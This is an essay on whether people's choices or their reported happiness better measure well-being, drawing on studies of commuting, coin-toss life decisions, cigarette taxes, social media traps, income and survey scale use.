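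Suppose pain rises to 8 out of 10 in the last minute of a ten-minute procedure. A second procedure is identical except for an eleventh minute, with pain of 4. If we add up the pain minute by minute, as Kahneman and colleagues propose, the second is worse by 4 points. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the first and 6 for the second, so patients should remember the longer one as less bad. Researchers tested this on 682 patients by leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. Those patients rated the procedure better overall.

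Such memories also affect choices. In 1993 Kahneman and three colleagues asked volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain.

These experiments concern minutes of discomfort, and generalizing from them to choices about careers and marriages would be a large step. Kahneman and colleagues also say that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgement makes it so. Freud preferred to think clearly even if that meant being in pain, which is not the mistake the volunteers made.

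### A prediction about people who are torn

For larger decisions, economists have tested a prediction about people who cannot make up their minds. Suppose a woman has been wondering for months whether to leave her job. The two options must look about equally good to her, or she would have decided by now. If people like her choose what they expect will make them happiest, and predict this well, those who leave should be as happy on average as those who stay.

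A similar prediction applies to people who accept a burden in return for a reward, such as a long commute in return for higher pay or cheaper housing. If people judge such bargains well and can move freely, they will accept a long commute only when the reward makes up for it, so commuters should be about as satisfied with their lives as similar people who work close to home.

Either prediction can fail without anyone having made a mistake. A woman may be torn about her marriage because she would be happier alone but wants to stay for her children. The timing of the survey also matters, because she must weigh years of her life but researchers ask her about one moment. A change that brings two miserable months and then a slow improvement may be exactly as good overall as no change, yet researchers who ask after six months will find that the people who changed are happier.

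### Tossing a coin over a life decision

The prediction about torn people is hard to test because those who leave a job or a partner differ from those who stay. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) dealt with this by letting a coin decide. In 2013 he set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. The questions ranged from whether to quit a job, the most popular of the important ones, to whether to get a tattoo. He collected 22,511 usable tosses and sent participants surveys two and six months later.

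The coin had some influence even on important decisions. Six months after the toss, people who got heads on an important question were 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. Because the toss was random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

Levitt estimated the effect of a change by dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had made the change. His figures imply that six months after a toss about an important decision, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If this gain came entirely from the 11 in every 100 people whom the coin had swayed, each of them gained 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or a little over 2 points. His exact estimate is 2.15 points with a standard error of 0.65, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.9 and 3.4 points. At two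 months the estimate was 0.55 points with a standard error of 0.50, too small to distinguish from zero. For less important decisions, he found no effect on happiness at either date.

The sign of the result is more believable than its size. For quitting a job, the six-month estimate is 5.2 points on the ten-point scale, enough to take a rather unhappy person to near-perfect happiness. Estimates like this are unstable because the coin swayed so few people. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If some people were disappointed to be told to stay where they were, and this left the tails group 0.1 points less happy six months later, the estimate would be too high by 0.1 ÷ 0.112, or about 0.9 points.

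The participants were also an unusual group. Levitt recruited most of them through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his popular economics books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to use a coin toss to help them make decisions such as whether to end a marriage. Perhaps such people are bad at making changes and had already waited far too long. Levitt answers that, if so, those who made a change should have been much happier after two months as well. This is not a strong reply, because the two-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of more than a point, and leaving a partner may well hurt at first.

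Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the experiment ended before some 3,700 people were due to get theirs. Drop-out biases the result only if happy people were more likely to answer after heads than after tails, or unhappy people after tails than after heads. Levitt checked this with surveys of friends and relatives whom some participants had named in advance. Among participants whose friends rated them happier than average, 77% of those who flipped heads and 75% of those who flipped tails had completed the six-month survey. For the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. These similar rates are reassuring, but each group had only about 100 to 150 people, so Levitt could have missed a moderate bias.

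People who have just left a job might also talk themselves into feeling that they did the right thing. The friends' ratings are some evidence against this too, because they showed about the same gap in happiness between those who had made a change and those who had not. But this comparison doesn't use the coin toss, and too few friends replied for Levitt to repeat the main estimate with their ratings.

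Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His experiment is the most direct test of the prediction, and it counts against the idea that torn people judge their future happiness correctly. But it provides no evidence about people who are not torn, and some participants may have hesitated for reasons that had little to do with their own happiness.

### Commuting

The best-known test of the prediction about burdens is Stutzer and Frey's *Stress That Doesn't Pay* (2008). They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year, and had 39,141 observations of about 19,000 working people between 1985 and 2003. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Stutzer and Frey compared each person's ratings in years with longer and shorter commutes, so a lasting trait such as gloominess could not explain the result. They did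 not hold income constant, because higher pay is one way commuters are supposed to gain.

Stutzer and Frey found that people were 0.20 points less satisfied when they travelled an hour each way to work than when they did not commute, compared with a loss of about 0.67 points from becoming unemployed. They called this the commuting paradox, because satisfaction would not change with the length of the commute if the rewards of a distant job made up for the journey.

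They also estimated how much more money commuters would need. The average journey of 22 minutes each way went with a loss of 0.1025 points, and an extra euro of monthly pay with a gain of 0.000218 points. The missing compensation is therefore

0.1025 ÷ 0.000218 ≈ €470 a month,

or about 35% of average pay. Stutzer and Frey warn readers to take this figure with a grain of salt. If an extra euro really did twice as much for satisfaction as they estimated, the answer would be only €235.

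Stutzer and Frey considered some explanations in which nobody had made a mistake. People were no more satisfied when their partners travelled further, which counts against the idea that the commuter's family gains what the commuter loses. Among people who had recently changed home or job, and so had a chance to choose again, the loss of satisfaction was only about half as large. The cost of moving house may therefore keep some people in long commutes and explain part of the paradox. Stutzer and Frey think the rest probably arises because people wrongly expect to get used to the journey.

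Later researchers have mostly failed to find the paradox. *It's driving her mad* (Roberts, Hodgson and Dolan, 2011) found that commuting harmed the psychological well-being of women in Britain but not of men. *The relationship between well-being and commuting revisited* (Dickerson, Hole and Munford, 2014) studied life satisfaction, using 62,786 observations from the same British panel. People with longer journeys were less satisfied than people with shorter ones, but the difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared each person's answers over time. In that comparison, an extra hour each way went with a loss of 0.012 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.021. Relative to how widely people's answers vary, that is about a tenth of the German effect.

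Dickerson and colleagues held household income constant, which should make commuting look worse because higher income is part of the reward for commuting. They still found no loss of well-being. They suggest that Britain and Germany may differ culturally, but they admit this is speculative, and it cannot explain the later German results. Lorenz (2018), in *Does Commuting Matter to Subjective Well-Being?*, used the same German panel for 2007 to 2013 and found no link between commuting and overall life satisfaction. Hirte and Illmann, in *Household decision making on commuting and the commuting paradox*, studied German couples as households and also found no sign of the paradox.

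Researchers generally agree that people with longer commutes are less satisfied with their free time. But economists would expect this even if commuters chose perfectly, since commuters give up time in exchange for something else. Researchers disagree about whether the exchange leaves commuters worse off overall, and some of this disagreement may come from how they model commuting time. *Commuting and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Ingenfeld, Wolbring and Bless, 2019) reports evidence that satisfaction does not fall in a straight line as commutes get longer. If only very long commutes do harm, a straight-line estimate could miss that harm.

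A more recent German study, *Take It Easy!* (2026), looks at employees whose firms moved to a new location. Longer commutes made them less satisfied, and the loss was about two and a half times larger for those without flexible working hours. Because the employees did not choose the change, the study is better evidence that commuting itself is unpleasant, but a poor test of how well people choose. Someone whose office moves 30 kilometres away gets a longer commute with no extra pay, so she would be worse off even if she judged her own happiness perfectly.

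The commuting paradox is therefore weak evidence that people choose badly. It may have held in Germany in the 1980s and 1990s, but it does not hold for commuters in general.

### Mispredicted feelings

Stutzer and Frey's preferred explanation belongs to a larger body of research on how well people predict their feelings, much of it by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, an error they call the *impact bias*. In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after their university granted or refused them tenure (a permanent post). The academics expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But among people who had already been through the decision, those refused tenure reported being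 about as happy as those granted it.

Wilson and Gilbert explain such errors in two ways. When people imagine an event, they focus on it and forget that they will spend most of their time on other things, such as work, meals and friends. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will find reasons to think that a bad outcome was for the best. Both explanations fit Levitt's result, since someone who overestimates how long she will grieve for a relationship may stay in it too long.

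One weakness of the tenure study is that different people made the predictions and reported the results. Linda Levine and colleagues questioned the impact bias more generally, arguing in 2012 that part of it comes from how researchers word their questions. A voter who is asked how she will feel if her candidate loses an election naturally describes her feelings about the election. If researchers later ask how she feels in general, her answer will be milder even if her prediction was correct. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias remains in studies that avoid this problem.

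Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer avoided both weaknesses in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2019). The German panel had for some years asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person's forecast with the satisfaction that person reported five years later. People who had recently married turned out to be less satisfied than they had expected, while people who had recently lost a husband or wife turned out to be more satisfied than they had expected. They also found errors in the forecasts people made after losing their jobs, and they attribute the errors at least partly to a failure to foresee how far people adapt.

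This is good evidence that people mispredict their satisfaction, but only indirect evidence about their choices. Nobody chooses to be widowed, and the newly married made their forecasts after the wedding. A couple who overestimate how happy they will be in five years may still be happier together than apart.

Unless psychologists can say in advance which things people adapt to, they can also use mistakes about adaptation to explain almost any mismatch between choices and happiness after the fact. The widowed seem to underestimate how far they will adapt, while Stutzer and Frey's commuters would have to overestimate it. Both may be true, since people might adapt to losing a spouse but never to commuting.

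### Cigarette taxes

People may also choose badly because they lack self-control, even if they predict their feelings perfectly. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005). If smokers weigh the pleasures and harms of smoking correctly, a tax can only make them worse off, because they could have smoked less without it. But if many want to stop and can't, a higher price may help them quit.

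Gruber and Mullainathan used surveys of happiness from the United States and Canada, where cigarette taxes changed at different times in different states and provinces. They predicted how likely each person was to smoke from characteristics such as age and education, then tested whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to everyone else. They used predicted rather than actual smoking because a tax rise changes who smokes. If the happiest smokers quit first, the remaining smokers would look less happy even if nobody's mood had changed. In both countries, likely smokers became happier when taxes rose.

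The result depends on how well the predictions work and on whether anything else changed for the same people at the same time. For example, a state may spend the revenue from a higher cigarette tax on health care, which would benefit poorer residents, who are also more likely to smoke.

In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (2015), Odermatt and Stutzer used a similar method with data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, but found that higher prices made likely smokers *less* satisfied with their lives. Smoking bans made little difference to most people but raised the satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit.

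The finding about bans fits the idea that some smokers lack self-control, and suggests why the studies of taxes conflict. A tax helps a smoker who quits because of it, but someone who goes on smoking just has less money. Whether smokers gain on average depends on how many quit, which could easily differ between countries and decades. A government therefore can't assume that taxing a harmful habit will make people with that habit happier.

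### TikTok, Instagram and collective traps

People may also be unhappy with a product they keep using because everyone else uses it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would later draw an offer at random and make it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

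The researchers then asked how much the students would need to be paid to deactivate if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants, including themselves, to deactivate. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) restates the published averages for current users.

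| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and the others have been asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would pay $24 to have the app removed from her campus, even though she behaves as though it is worth $55 to her when asked to quit by herself. An economist who recorded only the $55 would conclude that TikTok makes her better off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on their campus.

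The two answers are consistent. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, her present position is worth −$24, because she would pay $24 for everyone, herself included, to stop using it. She would need $55 to stop alone, so being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. She is therefore better off with TikTok than without it as long as the others stay, and better off still if they all leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. It has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself given what the others do, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all done something else.

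Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying on a platform they wished would disappear. The researchers repeated the experiment with smartphone maps to check whether the result came from a dislike of technology companies or confusion about the last question. Students placed a positive value on the maps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them.

The study has some weaknesses, several of which Bursztyn and colleagues point out. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may like social media less than other students do. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. The answers to the two questions about a world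 without the platform also do not match very well. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, only 33% of its users said yes, although 60% had put a negative value on it.

Unlike the studies of coin tosses and cigarettes, this evidence doesn't show that any student chose badly, since even perfectly informed and rational people can be caught in a trap. An economist who asks how much a student would need to be paid to quit TikTok while everyone else stays gets an accurate answer, but it doesn't show whether the student would be better off if the others quit too. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, it compares options on one menu, not one menu with another. The woman who scrolls through her video feed every night may be in the same position if her friends spend the next day discussing what they saw.

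Bursztyn and colleagues also found the trap through choices. They asked what students would pay for a campus without TikTok, and did not measure how happy anyone was with or without it. The study therefore uses one choice-based measure to criticize another, and both of its figures are measures of decision utility. If students wrongly predict what a campus without TikTok would be like, the $24 is as unreliable as the $55.

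In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The typical user had asked for about $100. Those who left reported slightly greater well-being than those who stayed, and they continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, published in 2025, Allcott and many colleagues found that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These effects are very small, but they suggest that people demand payment for a change that slightly improves how they feel.

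The results don't fit well with a simple version of the trap. These people left while nearly everyone else stayed, which should be the worst position, yet on average they felt slightly better. Perhaps missing out is less bad than people fear, in which case some users are making an individual mistake as well. Or perhaps users want Facebook for reasons other than how it makes them feel, such as following the news or hearing about a cousin's baby. A desire theorist would count these as benefits, though measures of mood would not capture them.

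### Income and happiness

If happiness depends on how people compare with each other, a whole society could pursue more money without becoming happier. The economist Richard Easterlin drew attention to this possibility in 1974. He found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

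One explanation is that people care about their income relative to everyone else's. In its simplest form,

happiness = *a* + *b* × log(own income ÷ average income),

where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is positive. If one woman doubles her income, she becomes happier. If everybody's income doubles, the ratio stays the same and nobody does. Each person then has a good reason to work longer hours for more pay, although they might all be happier if they agreed to work less. Easterlin later added an explanation that does involve individual error. People's aspirations rise along with their incomes, and they don't foresee this when they decide how hard to work for more money.

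Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox itself in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Using data from many more countries than Easterlin had, they found that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones. The difference is about as large as we would expect from comparing rich and poor people within one country. If only relative income mattered, average satisfaction would be the same in Denmark as in Burundi. They also found that satisfaction tends to rise as countries grow richer, though they accepted that the United States was an exception.

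Easterlin replied that comparing countries at one time cannot show how growth affects any of them. He also argued that short periods are misleading because happiness rises and falls with booms and recessions. Over longer periods, he and his colleagues continued to find no clear relation between growth and happiness. This part of the dispute is unresolved because few countries have asked the same question in the same way for long enough. The simple formula is harder to defend because it cannot explain the large differences between rich and poor countries.

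Researchers have made more progress on how individual income relates to day-to-day feelings. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that these stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that they kept improving well above that level. He had used a smartphone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and published an explanation. They found that for the least happy fifth or so, feelings improve with income up to about $100,000 and then level off, while for everyone else they keep improving.

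None of these surveys shows that money *causes* happiness, since cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries provide a better test. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) studied Swedish lottery players and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference lasted more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

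So people who want more money are probably not deceiving themselves, at least if they care about life satisfaction. But the evidence suggests that an extra pound matters less the more someone has. In nearly all of these studies, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases bring roughly equal gains. An extra £10,000 would then raise satisfaction about four times as much for someone who earns £20,000 as for someone who earns £100,000, since log(1.5) is about four times log(1.1). An economist who adds up what people would pay for a policy counts the £10,000 equally for both.

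## Whether reported happiness is a better measure

The studies of coin tosses, commuting and social media compare what people chose, or would need to be paid, with how happy or satisfied they were afterwards. A conflict between the two does not by itself show that people chose badly, or that governments should measure well-being by happiness instead. If a woman chose *x* and would have been happier with *y*, this shows that she made a mistake only if happiness is all that is good for her, or if happiness was what she was after.

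The first of these claims is hedonism, a substantive theory that many people reject. The second is a descriptive claim about her aims. If a man buys a boat only because he thinks sailing will make him happy, and it makes him miserable, even people who aren't hedonists can say he made a mistake by his own standards. A woman who leaves an easy job to nurse her dying father, expecting to be less happy, has not made that mistake. If her reported happiness drops by two points, only someone who thinks happiness is all that matters for her well-being can conclude from this that she is worse off.

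An economist could even draw the opposite conclusion. If people knowingly give up happiness for other things that are good for them, their choices reflect a part of their well-being that the survey misses. So it matters how often people do this and what they give up happiness for.

### Choosing the less happy option

Suppose you can choose between a job that pays $80,000 a year and lets you sleep 7.5 hours a night, and one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and lets you sleep about 6. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which job would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. They used 13 such scenarios and surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. Most participants answered both questions.

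The design distinguishes trading happiness for other goals from forecasting happiness badly. Someone who overestimates how much she will enjoy the money makes the same error in answering both questions, so if her answers conflict, she must either care about something besides her predicted happiness or have answered carelessly.

On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, but the conflicts followed a pattern. In the job scenario, 12% of the Denver patients thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, and only 1% gave the opposite combination. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. As a check, the researchers also asked about an imaginary choice between an apple and an orange, where little besides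 enjoyment was at stake. Only 5% of the students who expected a difference in happiness gave conflicting answers, with no clear pattern.

Careers produced one of the largest gaps. About 35% of students thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the more practical career, while 3% said the reverse. (These figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.)

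To find out what else the students cared about, Benjamin and colleagues had them compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. A student's own happiness was still by far the best predictor of choice. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, the other 11 aspects together explained 21%, and all 12 explained 41%. Some of the other aspects clearly mattered, though. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale for choice, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. In the career scenario the weights were much closer together, at 0.27 for the student's own happiness, 0.21 for the family's and 0.17 for purpose.

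Only 7% of the students said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they might regret one. Lack of self-control doesn't explain the results either. The researchers also asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and aims other than happiness still mattered in those answers.

These choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who thought it would make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when separate groups answered them.

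It is harder to say whether people who give up happiness are weighing things correctly. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues had argued that, in similar conflicts, people mistakenly give too much weight to considerations that sound like good reasons, such as a higher salary, and too little to how they will feel. A student who did this would sincerely deny having made a mistake, so the 7% figure does not refute their argument. But to say that she gives salary too much weight, we need a standard for the right weight. If we use her happiness as the standard, we have assumed what was in question.

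In a small pilot study, Benjamin and colleagues asked some students whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and in which case they expected to be happier. Most favoured 1990 on both questions, but among those whose answers conflicted, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked about a world with or without the freedoms women have gained in recent decades. This suggests that even if average happiness has not risen in the United States, people might still have good reason to prefer living there now.

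### Adding up feelings

The problem with reported happiness may be only that "happiness" is too narrow a word, in which case a survey could ask about more feelings. Bernheim and colleagues tested this in the same experiment that showed how people's choices exaggerate what they gain from a fairer division of money. They also let some participants take a fixed payment instead of making the decision, and the partner would then never hear about the decision. Participants benefited less from the payment when they chose it than when a computer assigned it, and being able to choose it made the other options feel worse. In most cases, economists who use such payments to measure how much people dislike being asked to give would therefore undervalue opportunities to give.

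Happiness reports did not solve the problem. Participants rated seven feelings, including happiness and overall satisfaction. The other ratings helped to predict their choices even when those two were known, so the two did not capture everything participants cared about. With everything else equal, moving the guilt rating from the bottom of its scale to the top made participants 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option. The same change in satisfaction with the money made them 28 points more likely to choose it.

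Inaccurate answers could produce a result like this, since a guilt rating might reflect unhappiness that the happiness rating missed. The researchers corrected for such errors using each participant's ratings from the previous round, and the estimates hardly changed. They also found that, compared with choices, reports of happiness and satisfaction gave too little weight to guilt and unfairness and too much to pride.

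In an example adapted from Bernheim and colleagues, Norman scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers are better, and has no other feelings that matter. If he counts both equally, his overall score is 4.5. If he gives hunger twice the weight of fatigue, it is (2 × 3 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4, and if he gives fatigue twice the weight of hunger, it is 5. When a researcher asks how "happy" he is, he answers 4, and when asked how "satisfied" he is, he answers 5. His feelings have not changed, but he weights them differently for each word, and nothing about the words shows which weights are right. They call this the aggregation problem.

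That is why they took the weights from people's choices. They argue that someone making a choice weighs her feelings in order to do well for herself, which is also what a policymaker wants for her, whereas someone answering a survey is only trying to interpret a word.

This is a fair criticism of surveys, but the solution assumes that people aim at their own good. A participant may refuse to take $4 when doing so would leave her partner with nothing, because she thinks it would be wrong, whether or not it would make her feel bad. Sen calls this commitment. The weight the researchers assign to guilt and unfairness partly reflects her principles and may exaggerate how much those feelings reduce her well-being. The ratings are also predictions of feelings, which people sometimes get wrong.

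### The experience machine

A hedonist can accept all these results. She could say that people evidently care about purpose, fairness and their families, but that only happiness is good for them. No study of what people choose can refute this, because it is a claim about value.

Nozick's experience machine is the classic argument against the missing premise. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in for life, even though you would never know you had, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of doing so. If he is right, someone who turns down the machine gives up happiness without making a mistake, and the premise is false.

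Some defenders of the machine describe a more attractive version, in which users make real choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world, but many critics of hedonism would still refuse to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists do better to admit that the objection is intuitively powerful and then explain the intuition away. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. To enjoy a game or a novel, we have to become absorbed in it, which is easier if we think it is worth doing for its own sake. So even if hedonism were true, we would be happier believing that it was false. Our belief that it is false is therefore poor evidence against it.

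This reply weakens the objection but does not support hedonism. The main support for hedonism comes from another intuition, that nothing can benefit us unless we enjoy it, and a critic could try to explain that away too.

Our reluctance to plug into the experience machine may also come more from a dislike of change than from a dislike of illusion. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it for their real lives, about which he told them nothing. About half preferred to stay. If contact with reality were as important as Nozick supposed, we would expect most to leave. But the half who wanted to leave were willing to give up a pleasant life for an unknown one just because it was real.

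The dispute over hedonism matters for surveys because a survey, like the hedonist's theory, does not count a deception that the person never discovers. A man whose friends secretly despise him, but who never finds out, will report that he is happy and satisfied. An official who relies on his answers must either hold that the deception does the man no harm or accept that the survey misses the harm.

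### What survey answers are evidence of

"Reported happiness" covers at least two things, mood and life satisfaction. Plant describes a struggling artist whose poverty and continual rejection make him miserable, but who judges that his life goes better as a painter than it would as an accountant. If a researcher asks about his mood, he will seem to be doing badly. He may give a much higher answer to the usual life satisfaction question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", which is answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

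Governments mostly ask about life satisfaction, partly because the question takes half a minute or less to answer. A detailed survey of feelings, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode, takes around 40 minutes. Answers about life satisfaction also seem to match people's choices more closely. In the Denver survey, they conflicted with choices in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness.

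Plant doesn't think that well-being consists in life satisfaction, but he thinks that asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is useful whatever well-being is. People can apply their own standards when they answer. Philosophers who disagree about the nature of well-being also tend to agree broadly about which lives go well, so a measure that suits one theory may also work for another. On this view, satisfaction is evidence of well-being, much as a high temperature is evidence of illness. We then don't have to assume that happiness is all that matters, but we do need some reason to think that the evidence is good.

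In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman argues that "happiness" is so ambiguous, and the objections to identifying it with welfare so serious, that economists do better to use preferences. He also rejects Kahneman's proposal to add up how people feel from moment to moment. Hausman denies that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, but he thinks preferences are better evidence of welfare than happiness is. A person's preferences can reflect everything she cares about, including the purpose and family ties for which the Cornell students would give up some happiness, while her mood reflects only part of it.

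This advantage depends on her being well informed, judging well and thinking of her own good. Patients who remember a longer and more painful procedure as the better one do not meet these conditions, and their minute-by-minute ratings of pain are surely better evidence of which procedure was worse for them. Hausman accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful. His argument is strongest for choices where people know what they are giving up.

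In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013), the legal scholar Matthew Adler considered how useful happiness surveys are as evidence of well-being under each of the main theories. He concluded that they are weak evidence both of how far people's rational preferences are satisfied and of whether they have objective goods. A woman who rates her life at 7 has not compared it with the life she would have if the government built a railway, and her answer may depend on her mood that day or on how her neighbours are doing. We could instead ask her directly whether she would prefer the railway. As for objective goods, a woman who has never been allowed to go to school may be quite satisfied without an education because she has learned not to expect one.

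Surveys seem a better measure of well-being if it consists in feelings, though a question about life satisfaction measures feelings only indirectly. Even weak evidence may be useful when the alternatives are also weak. People's answers about what they would pay can vary with the wording of the question, and a woman who has learned not to expect an education may not want one as a result.

### Two people and one scale

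Surveys also have a measurement problem that would remain even if everybody agreed that well-being is satisfaction with life, because people may use the same scale differently. Suppose we could measure satisfaction exactly, from 0 to 100. Ben uses the whole survey scale, from 0 to 10, so his answer is his true satisfaction divided by 10. Ann never answers below 3 or above 8, however her life goes, and her answer is 3 plus her true satisfaction divided by 20. Ann would benefit from a new clinic and Ben from a new bus route.

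| | Ann (clinic) | Ben (bus route) |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction before | 40 | 40 |
| Survey answer before | 5 | 4 |
| True satisfaction after | 80 | 70 |
| Survey answer after | 7 | 7 |
| True gain | 40 | 30 |
| Gain on the survey | 2 | 3 |

An official who relies on the survey wrongly concludes that Ann is better off than Ben to begin with and that the bus route would do more good than the clinic. Comparing each person's answers over time, as the commuting studies did, removes the first error but not the second. The 3 that Ann starts from cancels out when we subtract one of her answers from another, but a point on the survey still represents 20 units of satisfaction for her and only 10 for Ben.

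Researchers can try to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same thing. Suppose Ann and Ben both read descriptions of two invented people and rate how satisfied those people are. Ann gives them 4 and 6, and Ben gives them 2 and 6. The two lives differ by 2 points for Ann and 4 for Ben, so one of Ann's points is worth two of his. Her gain of 2 points then equals 4 of Ben's points, more than the 3 he gained, so the official would correctly build the clinic.

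In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and two other economists surveyed about 3,350 people online using questions of this kind, designed to have the same true answer for everyone. They found that people use scales differently and that the differences are correlated with characteristics such as age or education. Adjusting for this changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. The correction works only if people understand the common questions in the same way and rate their own lives by the standard they use for others. The second condition would fail if Ann rated her own life cautiously but a stranger's generously.

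A person can also start to use the scale differently over time. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argued in 2024 that this explains much of the Easterlin paradox. They suggest that as life improves, people expect more of a life they would rate 10, so their ratings stay level even though they are better off. Using old American surveys in which people also rated their past lives, they estimated that well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. This estimate depends on people remembering their earlier satisfaction accurately, and the results from the colonoscopy patients give reason to doubt that they do.

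### The distance between answers

Even if everyone uses a scale in the same way, we may not know how far apart the answers are. "Very happy" is better than "pretty happy", which is better than "not too happy", but the first gap may be larger or smaller than the second. The numbers in an economist's utility function are likewise only a ranking.

Suppose all ten people in one village say they are pretty happy, while in another village four say they are very happy and six say they are not too happy. If we score "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" as 1, 2 and 3, the first village averages 2 and the second 1.8. If very happy people are in fact much happier than the rest, we might instead score the answers 1, 2 and 4, which keeps them in the same order. The first village still averages 2, but the second now averages 2.2.

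Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that this problem is very general. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use the survey answers to estimate both. But if *h* is a person's happiness on that scale, we could use the scale *e*<sup>*ch*</sup> instead, for any positive number *c*. This keeps everyone in the same order and stretches out the differences at the top. The group's mean becomes

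*e*<sup>*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2</sup>,

which depends on the spread of happiness as well as its original average. If group A has μ = 1 and σ = 1, and group B has μ = 0.8 and σ = 1.2, group A is happier on the first scale. On the new scale with *c* = 1, the exponents are 1.5 for A and 1.52 for B, so B is happier. If the less happy group has the smaller spread, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. Within this model, the ranking is safe only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

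Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the Easterlin paradox, and reversed the standard result in every one. Critics have mostly disputed their claim that the scales they used to do this were plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that reversals usually require people to use the scale very unevenly, so that a step near one end covers far more happiness than a step near the other. They cited evidence that people space their answers roughly evenly. In German data, they found that a reversal was either impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined.

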